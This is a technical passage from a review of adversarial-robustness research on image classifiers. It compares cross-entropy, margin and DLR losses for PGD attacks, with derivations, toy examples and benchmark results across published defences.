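All the attacks in the first two columns used 40 steps and one start. On the network itself, cross-entropy was slightly stronger, by 0.8 percentage points, or about 80 of the 10,000 test images. Adding starts and steps made a bigger difference than changing the loss. Cross-entropy lowered the accuracy to 90.4% with 20 random starts, and to 89.3% with 20 starts and 100 steps.

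The confidence parameter should make almost no difference in the first column. Until the label changes, the hinge has the same gradient for $\kappa = 0$ and $\kappa = 50$, so two runs from the same start follow the same path to their first success. The gradient then becomes zero with $\kappa = 0$ and the image stops moving, while with $\kappa = 50$ the image moves further past the decision boundary. If the plain margin row used $\kappa = 0$, as Carlini and Wagner mostly did, the gap between 94.0% and 93.9% probably comes from the random starts. The extra margin is useful for transferred examples, and $\kappa = 50$ did better on them.

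On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8$, cross-entropy left 45.8% accuracy after 20 steps and the margin loss left 46.8% after 30, so the margin loss was weaker even with more steps. The same group's entries in its public contest, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), allow a fairer comparison on another network trained in the same way. With 20 steps each, cross-entropy left 47.04% and the margin loss 47.76%. With a single step, the margin loss was stronger, leaving 54.92% compared with 55.55% for cross-entropy. These gaps are all one point or less, and none of the figures come with a measure of variation between random starts.

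The only large gap is for examples transferred from a retrained copy of the CIFAR-10 network, which left 64.2% accuracy with cross-entropy and 78.7% with the margin loss. One reason to doubt that the loss itself caused this gap is that the attacks again used different numbers of steps, 7 and 30. A stronger reason is that in the contest, examples from a similar public network left 63.39% accuracy with cross-entropy and 64.38% with the margin loss.

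The confidence parameter could explain the discrepancy. Carlini and Wagner's transfer tests showed that examples made with $\kappa = 0$ transfer poorly. If Mądry and colleagues used $\kappa = 0$ for the 78.7% figure and their released script, which sets $\kappa$ to 50, for the contest, the gap should shrink in this way. They do not report $\kappa$ for either result, so this is a guess.

### The first-order conjecture

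Mądry and colleagues conjectured more broadly from their experiments that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, will find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a system has to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power.

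Their main evidence is that PGD reached similar losses from different random starts. In each run, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off. For five images from each dataset, they repeated the attack from 100,000 starting points, and the final losses clustered closely, without outliers. The runs reached different maxima, about as far apart as one would expect for random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Networks trained against PGD also resisted the other attacks tested, including PGD with the margin loss.

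This evidence cannot rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss, as the paper acknowledges. *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, the slides for a talk on the same work by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, lists as a key caveat that there could be much better attacks that first-order methods cannot easily find.

The experiment with 100,000 restarts also measured cross-entropy rather than labels, and runs that end at nearly the same cross-entropy can still end with different labels. The MNIST results show that this matters, because 20 random starts broke about 280 more images than a single start. The clustering also wouldn't reveal a bias in the loss itself. If the ball contained both copy A and copy B from the earlier example, a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would choose copy B, which has the higher loss and the correct label, over copy A, which is adversarial. The attack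 could therefore fail even if every restart ended at the same maximum.

The comparison with the margin loss was the paper's only direct test of the conjecture, and the margin loss did slightly worse. This result supports the conjecture for these networks, but only weakly, because each margin attack had a single start. Later attacks lowered the accuracy of both networks further.

Mądry and colleagues had to revise one of their claims for a related reason. The first version of their paper reported that the MNIST network, although trained for $L_\infty$, also had quite good accuracy against $L_2$ changes as large as 4.5. They later found that an attack that uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients, was far more effective in $L_2$ than PGD. The network's first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which they suggest masks the gradient.

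## What changes when the margin loss replaces cross-entropy

When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD directly on their own networks, cross-entropy and the margin loss gave robust accuracies within about one percentage point of each other. The formulas for the two losses explain why the results can be close and when they should differ.

### The goal

The margin loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has the largest logit. As Croce and Hein point out, the largest margin loss in the ball is positive whenever the ball contains an adversarial example. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove that if the largest margin loss is negative, the ball contains no adversarial example. An attacker who could always find the maximum would know the exact robust accuracy and not just an upper bound.

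With more than two classes, there is no value of cross-entropy at which the label always changes. Write $m$ for the margin loss and $K$ for the number of classes. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_y}$ turns cross-entropy into

$$-\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{z_i - z_y}\Big).$$

The sum has $K-1$ positive terms, and the largest of them is $e^m$. Therefore

$$\log(1 + e^m) \;\le\; -\log p_y \;\le\; \log\big(1 + (K-1)\,e^m\big).$$

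The predicted label changes at $m = 0$, where the two bounds on cross-entropy are $\ln 2$ and $\ln K$. The label is always correct when cross-entropy is below $\ln 2$ and always wrong when it is above $\ln K$, but it can be either in between. With two classes the bounds are equal, so this uncertainty disappears. The uncertain range is 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

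Suppose a network gives an image probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, with the true class listed first. It classifies the image correctly, and the cross-entropy is 1.08. If it gives another image probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0, it classifies that image incorrectly, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. Cross-entropy ranks the two images in the wrong order, as it did copies A and B of the cat image. Robey and colleagues generalize this example to $K$ classes, with one image whose probability is spread almost evenly over all of them and another that is almost tied between two. As $K$ grows, the first image's cross-entropy grows without limit, while the second's stays near 0.69.

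Robey and colleagues explain the problem in terms of bounds. If a wrong label counts as an error of 1 and a correct label as 0, cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is an upper bound on the error. A defender can push the error down by lowering this bound, but an attacker can raise it without raising the error. They conclude that the defender should keep minimising cross-entropy while the attacker maximises the margin loss, so the two no longer optimise the same quantity.

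They also construct a case in which an attack fails even if it maximises cross-entropy perfectly. A linear classifier takes two input values and chooses among three classes. Changing the inputs by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ makes the true class's logit $1 - \delta_2$ and the other two logits $-\delta_1$ and $\delta_1$. The attacker may move the input by an $L_2$ distance of up to 0.8.

| Attack | Change | Logits (true class first) | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
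|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | −0.20 |
| Largest margin loss | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

The first row gives the true maximum of cross-entropy in the ball, so more steps or restarts would not help. This example depends on the $L_2$ limit, because any change to the first value leaves less room to change the second. In an $L_\infty$ ball of the same radius, the attacker can change both values by 0.8, and the largest cross-entropy is at a corner where the label is wrong.

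Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They broke or weakened thirteen published defences, many of which had been tested with inconsistent losses. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its designers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes, without subtracting the true class's score. That loss can grow when all the scores rise together, which leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues subtracted the true class's score and attacked each wrong class in turn. With the defence set to reject 5% of clean images, its robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, but because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the subtraction.

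An inconsistent loss can still produce a strong attack. Another of the thirteen defences takes a majority vote among three networks that compute with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three sets of probabilities and maximised the cross-entropy of the average. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because two networks can outvote the third however confident it is. With 100 steps of PGD, the attack nevertheless reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 1.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. The designers had reported 13.5% at a larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.1.

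The guarantee for the margin loss is also limited in practice. It assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, which PGD may fail to do on a neural network, and that the defence outputs the class with the largest logit. Attacking a defence that also rejects suspicious inputs requires a different loss.

### The direction of the gradient

The gradient of cross-entropy combines the gradient of the true logit, weighted by $p_y - 1$, with those of the wrong logits, weighted by their probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to one, $1 - p_y$ is the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. Substituting that sum pairs each wrong logit with the true one:

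$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y) = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x(z_i - z_y) = (1 - p_y) \sum_{i \ne y} w_i\, \nabla_x(z_i - z_y), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_y}.$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to one, so the last sum is an average over all the rivals of the true class, weighted by their probabilities. If $r$ is the rival with the largest logit, the gradient of the margin loss is

$$\nabla_x m = \nabla_x(z_r - z_y).$$

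Cross-entropy therefore moves the image in a direction that is a compromise among all the rival classes, while the margin loss considers only the top rival. Yu and colleagues derive an equivalent formula in their analysis of rounding errors. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) derives the targeted version, in which the attacker raises the target's logit relative to an average of all the others.

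For the cat image with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the dog class has a weight of 0.73 and the bird class 0.27, and the factor $1 - p_y$ is 0.33. The true class's logit affects the factor but not the weights, which depend only on the gaps between the rivals. If the top rival leads all the others by $g$ logits, its weight is

$$w_r = \frac{1}{1 + (K-2)\,e^{-g}}.$$

If the strongest wrong class leads every other wrong class by 5 logits, it gets 95% of the weight that the cross-entropy gradient puts on wrong classes when there are ten classes, but only 13% when there are 1,000. On ImageNet, most of the gradient can therefore come from hundreds of classes that are each very unlikely.

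Larger logits widen the gaps between rival classes, so the cross-entropy gradient puts more of its weight on the top rival. On a very confident network, the gradients of the two losses therefore point in nearly the same direction, as long as the cross-entropy gradient does not round to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant prevents this rounding on a distilled network, but it also spreads the weight over more rivals.

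*Robust Federated Inference* (2025) tests ways of combining the predictions of several models when an attacker controls some of them. It gives the usual reason for using the margin loss in PGD, which is that "instead of penalizing all classes equally", this loss concentrates on the two most likely ones. This overstates the contrast, because cross-entropy weights the rival classes by their probabilities and treats them equally only when those probabilities are equal.

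It is also unclear whether concentrating on one rival class is always better. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that cross-entropy gives the attack several directions to explore but makes it hard to concentrate on any of them. Yu and colleagues object that the margin loss ignores the remaining logits, which could weaken the attack.

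Xie and colleagues also point out an exact relation between the losses:

$$z_r - z_y = -\log p_y + \log p_r.$$

The margin loss is cross-entropy plus the logarithm of the most likely wrong class's probability. In the earlier example, copy B has a higher cross-entropy than copy A (1.03 compared with 0.90), but its most likely wrong class has a lower probability (0.32 compared with 0.49). Adding the logarithms of these probabilities, −1.13 and −0.70, gives margin losses of −0.1 for copy B and 0.2 for copy A, so the adversarial example, copy A, now has the higher loss.

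With two classes, the only rival always has weight 1, so the gradients of the two losses differ only by the positive factor $1 - p_y$, which the sign step discards. Two PGD runs with the same starting point and step size therefore visit the same images until the label changes, unless the factor underflows to zero. The runs also match in an $L_2$ ball if the attacker divides the gradient by its length, as attackers usually do. A two-class problem therefore can't reveal any difference between the directions of the two losses' gradients.

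With more classes, the two attacks take the same step whenever the weighted average has the same sign as the top rival's gradient at every pixel. This is certain to happen when all the rivals agree on the signs, and likely when the top rival has nearly all the weight. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) report in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that the two losses perform equally well on most models, which they find unsurprising because the losses are so closely related.

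### An example with two pixels

A small linear classifier shows how the compromise direction can fail. It has three classes and two pixels, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.4. The differences between the rivals' logits and the true logit are

$$z_1 - z_y = -1 + \delta_1 - 2\delta_2, \qquad z_2 - z_y = -1.5 - 3\delta_1 + \delta_2.$$

The gradients of these differences are $(1, -2)$ for the first rival and $(-3, 1)$ for the second. On the original image the first rival has 62% of the weight and the second 38%, so the weighted average of the gradients is about $(-0.51, -0.87)$. Both components are negative, so a step of 0.4 takes the cross-entropy attack to $(-0.4, -0.4)$. The weighted average there is about $(-0.90, -0.58)$. Another step in the same direction would leave the ball, and clipping returns the image to the same corner.

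The margin loss uses only the first rival's gradient, $(1, -2)$. Its sign step raises the first pixel and lowers the second, which takes the image to $(0.4, -0.4)$.

| Change | First rival's difference | Second rival's difference | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), original | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.46 | correct |
| (−0.4, −0.4), cross-entropy attack | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.72 | correct |
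| (0.4, −0.4), margin attack | +0.2 | −3.1 | 0.82 | wrong |
| (−0.4, 0.4) | −2.2 | +0.1 | 0.80 | wrong |
| (0.4, 0.4) | −1.4 | −2.3 | 0.30 | correct |

The cross-entropy attack fails because a different rival class determines the sign of the gradient at each of the two pixels. The first rival has more weight, but the second rival's gradient at the first pixel is three times as large, so the second rival determines the sign there. The first rival determines the sign at the second pixel. Both rivals gain on the true class, but neither overtakes it, although either could have if the attack had targeted that rival alone.

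This failure differs from the one in Robey and colleagues' example, where the largest cross-entropy belonged to a correctly classified image. Here the largest cross-entropy in the ball is 0.82, at the corner that the margin attack reaches. Cross-entropy is the right objective in this case, but the attack that uses it stops at a local maximum.

Cross-entropy often succeeds if the attack begins from a random start. The average gradient points to the failing corner only while the first rival has between a third and three quarters of the weight. If the run starts where one rival is further ahead, that rival determines both signs and the attack succeeds. With very small steps, cross-entropy succeeds from about 54% of the starting points in the ball, compared with all of them for the margin loss.

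The result reverses if the first rival's gradient is $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, -2)$. The margin attack still follows this rival to $(0.4, -0.4)$ because it is closest at the start, but the rival cannot win anywhere in the ball. Its difference at that corner is −0.2, and the attack stays there with a correct label. The cross-entropy attack first goes to $(-0.4, -0.4)$, where the second rival is ahead of the first and has 57% of the weight. The average gradient then points towards a higher second pixel, and after two more steps the attack reaches $(-0.4, 0.4)$, where the second rival leads the correct class by 0.1.

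Gowal and colleagues explain this weakness by showing that, on a linear classifier, both cross-entropy and the margin loss are convex functions of the input. A convex function can have local maxima at several corners of the ball, and the starting point determines which one the attack reaches. They illustrate this for the margin loss with a single input value and three classes. As the value rises, one wrong class's score approaches the true class's score but never exceeds it, while the other wrong class's score exceeds it as the value falls. If the attack starts on the wrong side, it raises the value and ends at a correctly classified input.

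Neither toy example shows how often such conflicts between rivals occur on real networks, which only tests on many trained models can settle.

### The size of the gradient

The factor $1 - p_y$ makes the untargeted cross-entropy gradient tiny at a confidently classified image and much larger near the decision boundary. The factor approaches 1 after the label changes. When the logits are large, the cross-entropy loss $\log(1 + \sum e^{z_i - z_y})$ is close to zero while the label is correct and close to $m$ once it is wrong. The loss is then almost a hinge, but it is flat before the attack succeeds, when the attacker most needs a gradient.

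The sign step removes the factor, so the ordinary $L_\infty$ attack is affected only when the gradient underflows. Without the sign step, the difference between the losses can be large. Tramèr and colleagues noticed a large difference in the published tests of a 2019 defence that tries to detect adversarial examples. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin loss. They write that the gap is typically a few percentage points or less, so they suspected an error and read the code.

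The designers had written their own version of PGD, which multiplied the step size by the raw gradient rather than by its sign. Tramèr and colleagues report that the cross-entropy gradient's length is often $10^{-5}$ or lower when a network is confident, and can be as large as 1 when two classes are almost tied. The margin gradient's length tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. When the network is confident about an image, the unsigned attack therefore hardly changes the image under cross-entropy but changes it by a normal amount under the margin loss.

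A larger step size would not have solved this. A step large enough for a gradient of $10^{-5}$ is 100,000 times too large for a gradient of 1, and both can occur in a single run. Using a single constant $c$ causes the same problem in the original attack, so Carlini and Wagner's argument for logits does apply to PGD without the sign. The 8.5% and 32% are not a fair comparison, because the margin loss's apparent advantage came from the missing sign.

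The designers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left out the sign on purpose. The choice also affected the defence, which counts the PGD steps needed to change an input's label and rejects the input if it takes too many. The count is supposed to measure the distance to the decision boundary. Without the sign, the count also depends on the size of the gradient, so a confident network can need many steps even when the boundary is close. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with the sign.

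In semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel of an image, the factor $1 - p_y$ matters even when the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. The attacker usually sums the cross-entropy over all pixels and takes the sign of the gradient of that sum, so each pixel's contribution keeps its own factor. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 at one pixel and 0.01 at another, the factors are 0.01 and 0.99. The second pixel, which the network already labels wrongly, gets 99 times the weight of the first.

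*TsallisPGD* (2026) gives this as one reason why PGD with cross-entropy has difficulty changing the predicted labels of high-confidence pixels. It proposes a bounded loss that lets the attacker control where the gradient is largest. A margin loss would remove the factor, and a hinge would also ignore pixels that the network already misclassifies by a large enough margin. The same imbalance should arise whenever an attacker averages gradients before taking the sign, for example over a defence's random choices.

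Other update rules fall between the two extremes. Gowal and colleagues treat the sign as part of the optimiser, separate from the loss. They generally got the most consistent results with Adam, which divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This division cancels a constant factor in the gradient but not one that changes quickly from step to step, so the loss can affect the size of Adam's steps as well as their direction. They usually start tuning an attack with Adam and the margin loss.

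### The flat region after success

Once the largest wrong-class logit exceeds the true-class logit by the confidence parameter $\kappa$, Carlini and Wagner's hinge loss has zero gradient and PGD stops moving the image. With cross-entropy, PGD keeps moving the image after the attack succeeds, because the factor $1 - p_y$ in the gradient is then at its largest.

This usually makes no difference to robust accuracy at a fixed $\varepsilon$, since a narrow misclassification counts as much as a confident one. It can matter when the attack checks only its last image, because with cross-entropy or a large $\kappa$ a later step may undo a success. With $\kappa = 0$, the image stops changing once it is misclassified.

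The flat region matters more when the defence checks how confident the network is. Tramèr and colleagues studied a detector that adds random noise to an input and rejects it if the logits change too much. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop very close to the decision boundary, where a little noise often changes the label again. PGD without a cut-off continues until the wrong class has an unusually large lead. The detector could catch both kinds of example. Tramèr and colleagues instead made examples whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught at most 17% of these examples.

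A cut-off also helps an attacker who has a second goal. In another version of the defence with one detector per class, an ordinary classifier chooses the label and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the input. Tramèr and colleagues raised the target class's logit until it led by a small $\kappa$, then raised only the score of the target's detector. The defence ignores the classifier's confidence, so a larger lead would have used up part of the permitted change for no benefit. The small lead made the wrong label less likely to change while the attack raised the detector's score.

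With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, this attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. The drop can't all be attributed to the cut-off, because the designers' own attack also switched to the detectors once the label was wrong. But it then maximised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes, even if the classifier had chosen a different class. Tramèr and colleagues corrected this mismatch and also attacked each wrong class separately.

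Adversarial examples need a larger logit lead to transfer to other models. A large $\kappa$ provides this lead, but cross-entropy can fall short of it in targeted attacks. The gradient of the targeted cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_t$, contains the factor $1 - p_t$, so it shrinks after the attack succeeds. With two classes, a lead of 20 logits reduces this factor to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 targeted examples on an ImageNet network. With cross-entropy, the target logit's lead over those of competing classes grew rapidly in the first few steps and then levelled off. Further steps lowered all these logits together. With a loss that simply raised the target's logit, the lead kept growing, and the examples fooled a second network much more often. Dividing the logits by 5 or 20 before computing cross-entropy also kept the lead growing.

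Weng and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the vanishing gradient. That explanation seems incomplete for attacks that take sign steps, because the sign discards the gradient's size and a lead of 10 logits is far too small to make the gradient underflow to zero. The gradient's direction probably matters too. Cross-entropy weights each rival class by its current probability, so it mainly moves the image away from the most likely rivals, and it can do this by lowering their logits without raising the target's. Dividing the logits changes these weights as well as the gradient's size, so its success does not show which change was responsible.

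## Which loss gives the stronger attack: measurements across defences

In their 2020 paper on reliable evaluation, Croce and Hein compared three losses on 43 published models that other researchers had trained to resist $L_\infty$ changes. The losses were cross-entropy, the margin loss and their own difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides a margin loss by another logit difference so that rescaling the logits has no effect. The models covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and every attack used 100 steps and five random starts per image.

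A badly chosen step size can weaken an attack with any loss, so Croce and Hein ran seven versions of PGD. Six used a fixed step of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ or $2\varepsilon$, with or without momentum. The seventh, Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the image with the highest loss so far. The table gives the mean robust accuracy over all 43 models, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

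| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-step version ($\varepsilon/4$, momentum) | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

With Auto-PGD, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered the mean by 4.5 points, whereas switching from fixed-step PGD to Auto-PGD lowered it by only one or two.

### What the average hides

A few models produce most of that gap. The next table shows Auto-PGD results for seven CIFAR-10 networks. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises predictions that change under attack. Atzmon and colleagues (2019) trained their network by controlling its level sets, the surfaces on which its outputs are constant. Pang and colleagues (2020) replaced cross-entropy as the training loss, and released one network with adversarial training and one without. Wang and Zhang (2019) altered both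 the images and the labels during training. (The margin column is cut to one decimal place.)

| Model | Clean images | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.56% | 45.6% | 46.03% |
| Rice and colleagues, adversarial training | 85.34% | 56.76% | 55.0% | 55.72% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.08% | 53.9% | 54.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 78.94% | 40.0% | 44.50% |
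| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.91% | 44.1% | 44.56% |
| Pang and colleagues, without it | 93.52% | 85.58% | 0.1% | 0.49% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 67.77% | 63.8% | 36.58% |

On the three models in the top rows, which rely on fairly standard adversarial training, the losses give results within two points of each other, and cross-entropy gives the strongest attack on the network by Mądry and colleagues. On the network that Pang and colleagues trained without adversarial examples, the attack with cross-entropy suggests excellent robustness, but the attack with the margin loss shows that there is almost none.

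The mean gap of 4.5 points over 43 models adds up to 195 points. That last network contributes 85 of them, the one by Atzmon and colleagues contributes 39, and an MNIST network contributes 24, with an accuracy of 23.8% under cross-entropy and 0% under the margin loss. On the other 40 models, the margin loss leads by an average of 1.2 points. Cross-entropy was stronger on at least 14 of the 43 models.

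DLR's smaller lead over the margin loss also comes from three networks, on which DLR was stronger by 27, 15 and 14 points. On the rest, DLR was weaker by an average of 0.4 points. Croce and Hein still preferred DLR because its failures were less severe. When they took the best result for each loss over all seven versions of PGD, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points stronger.

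Some of these networks were also unusually sensitive to the step size. On a second network by Wang and Zhang, plain PGD with DLR left 61.40% accuracy with steps of $\varepsilon/10$ and 38.23% with steps of $2\varepsilon$, which can cross the whole ball in one step. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss surface so much that an informed random search works better than following the gradient. A weak result with one loss on such a network may therefore be due as much to the optimiser as to the loss.

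For six further models trained against $L_2$ changes, the differences between the losses were marginal.

### Dividing the logits

On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, all seven versions of PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at exactly 78.94%. Seven working attacks would be very unlikely to produce identical results. A gradient of zero almost everywhere would explain the match, because the images would then stay at their random starting points.

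Croce and Hein tested this by dividing the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 before computing cross-entropy. Division does not change any of the network's decisions. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with $\varepsilon = 0.031$ and counted how many entries of the gradient were exactly zero. Without division, nearly all the entries were zero. As the divisor grew, the zeros disappeared and the attack became much stronger. The attack had therefore been weakened by rounding, which had also protected defensively distilled networks, and an attacker could have avoided the problem without changing the loss.

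The scale of the logits can matter on ordinary robust models too. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) multiplied the logits of a TRADES model by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and its accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy changed markedly. Large factors make the gradient round to zero, and small ones spread its weight almost evenly over the wrong classes.

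### Randomised defences

Some defences add noise or make other random choices, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. Croce and Hein attacked nine such cases on CIFAR-10 with Auto-PGD, and cross-entropy beat DLR on all nine, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. They explain that cross-entropy lowers the network's confidence in the true class, which helps when the next random draw could undo a narrow misclassification.

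The nine out of nine result is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because six of the cases are versions of a single defence, JEM, which trains a classifier to model the images as well as their labels. Croce and Hein judged that randomness had little influence on JEM, so they attacked its simplest version as if it were deterministic and reused the resulting images on the other versions. The table gives results at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for the simplest version of JEM and for the three non-JEM cases, in which they averaged 20 gradients before each step.

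| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of noisy networks | 48.81% | 49.37% |
| Random masking and reconstruction, with adversarial training | 30.1% | 31.9% |
| Random masking and reconstruction, without it | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| JEM, simplest version | 7.19% | 12.63% |

Cross-entropy's largest lead is on JEM, where randomness hardly matters, so something else must explain at least that lead. The comparison also leaves out the margin loss without a cut-off. Like cross-entropy, that loss still gives the attack a gradient to follow after the label has changed, so it might have done as well.

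### Later models

Newer defences have surpassed those in the 2020 comparison. The strongest CIFAR-10 models in that comparison kept about 60% accuracy, while the ten leading models that Xie and colleagues tested kept between 65% and 72% under Auto-PGD with the margin loss.

Three later tests each compared the losses within a single attack. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) used Auto-PGD on 19 models. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) used plain PGD on 25 models, with 100 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$. The attack started from the original image rather than a random point, which removes chance from the comparison. Xie and colleagues tested 29 models from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. The table gives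 the margin loss's average lead over cross-entropy, calculated from the three tests' results.

| Test | Dataset | Models | Margin loss's mean lead | Models on which cross-entropy was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 19 | 2.6 points | 4 |
| Antoniou and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 15 | 1.5 points | 2 |
| Antoniou and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 6 | 2.6 points | 0 |
| Antoniou and colleagues | ImageNet | 4 | 0.8 points | 0 |
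| Xie and colleagues (Auto-PGD) | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.0 points | 0 |
| Xie and colleagues (Auto-PGD) | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 2.9 points | 0 |
| Xie and colleagues (Auto-PGD) | ImageNet | 11 | 0.8 points | 6 |

The tests share some models, so they are not fully independent, but their results agree on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The margin loss is usually stronger by one to three points, and it was stronger in every test on the newest models. It also beat DLR on all 25 models that Antoniou and colleagues tested, mostly by less than a point. The rescaling in DLR evidently brings no benefit on well-behaved networks.

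On ImageNet, the margin loss's lead over cross-entropy in the test by Xie and colleagues comes almost entirely from one model, on which it was 7.7 points stronger. On the other ten models, the two losses differ by less than 0.1 points on average. This is surprising because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and cross-entropy can spread most of its gradient over hundreds of unlikely ones, so one would expect it to do worst there. Spreading the gradient seems to do less harm than one would expect from the formula, or else the margin loss has a weakness of its own on ImageNet that cancels its advantage.

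The exception is a "Mixing" model, which combines the outputs of an accurate classifier and a robust one. The Mixing model for CIFAR-10 had the largest gap on that dataset, at 5.3 points. Even among current defences, an unusual way of producing the logits can make cross-entropy look much weaker than the alternatives.

### Different losses break different images

Two attacks with the same success rate can succeed on different images. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, ran 500 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and 500 steps of a Carlini–Wagner attack confined to the same $L_\infty$ ball, on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training. Both attacks broke the same 54.7% of the test images. PGD alone broke another 1.8%, and the Carlini–Wagner attack alone broke another 1.6%. Robust accuracy is about 43.5% under either attack alone, but 41.9% if an image counts as broken when at least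 one attack succeeds.

Some of PGD's failures resemble the invented copies A and B of the cat image. For one picture, PGD reduced the true class's probability to 30%, but the attack failed because the largest wrong class reached only 20%. Another altered version of the same picture did fool the network, with 35% on the true class and 57% on a wrong class, even though its cross-entropy was lower (1.06 compared with 1.20).

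Liu and colleagues call such images "high-loss non-adversarial examples" and looked for them on six adversarially trained networks. On one of these, PGD failed on 190 images where the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded, even though PGD's versions had an average cross-entropy 0.105 higher than the Carlini–Wagner versions. They put the overall rate at 1.5% to 3%, so the problem is uncommon on such networks. The margin loss's own failures are about as frequent.

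Antoniou and colleagues exploited this difference between the losses by using cross-entropy for the first 50 steps of a run and the margin loss for the last 50. This beat 100 steps with either loss alone on all 25 models, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered robust accuracy by about one point more than the better single loss did. *MOS-Attack* (2025) describes combining several losses in this way as a recent trend.

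### Defences that looked strong under cross-entropy

Some training methods widen the gap of one or two points between losses, and a gap that differs between defences can change their ranking. Liu and colleagues attacked a larger CIFAR-10 network after ordinary adversarial training and after three variants of it. One variant, MART, treats misclassified training images differently from the rest. The table shows robust accuracy, calculated from their success rates.

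| Training | PGD, cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner in the same ball |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 42.1% | 41.9% |
| MART | 48.5% | 42.3% |
| HAT | 51.2% | 46.0% |
| LOAT | 53.2% | 49.1% |

MART appears to add 6.4 points of robustness under PGD with cross-entropy but only 0.4 under the other attack, so a developer who used only cross-entropy would greatly overestimate the improvement. Under the other attack, HAT keeps a little under half of its apparent gain, and LOAT keeps about two thirds.

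The loss may not be the only cause. Liu and colleagues describe their Carlini–Wagner attack as minimising the size of the change, which PGD does not do. The ranking also reversed in the $L_2$ ball, where the same attack broke 45% of the images on MART and PGD broke 58%.

Geometry-aware reweighting is a clearer case. During training, it counts how many PGD steps each image needs before the network misclassifies it. The fewer steps an image needs, the larger its weight in the training loss. The method's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.76% under 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training.

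Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the model and found that multiplying its logits by 10 before computing cross-entropy lowered its accuracy to 43.89%. With 40 steps and five random starts, accuracy fell to 43.27%, below the 46.08% reported for ordinary adversarial training under the same attack without rescaling. Running PGD for longer, with 200 small steps, had barely lowered the accuracy.

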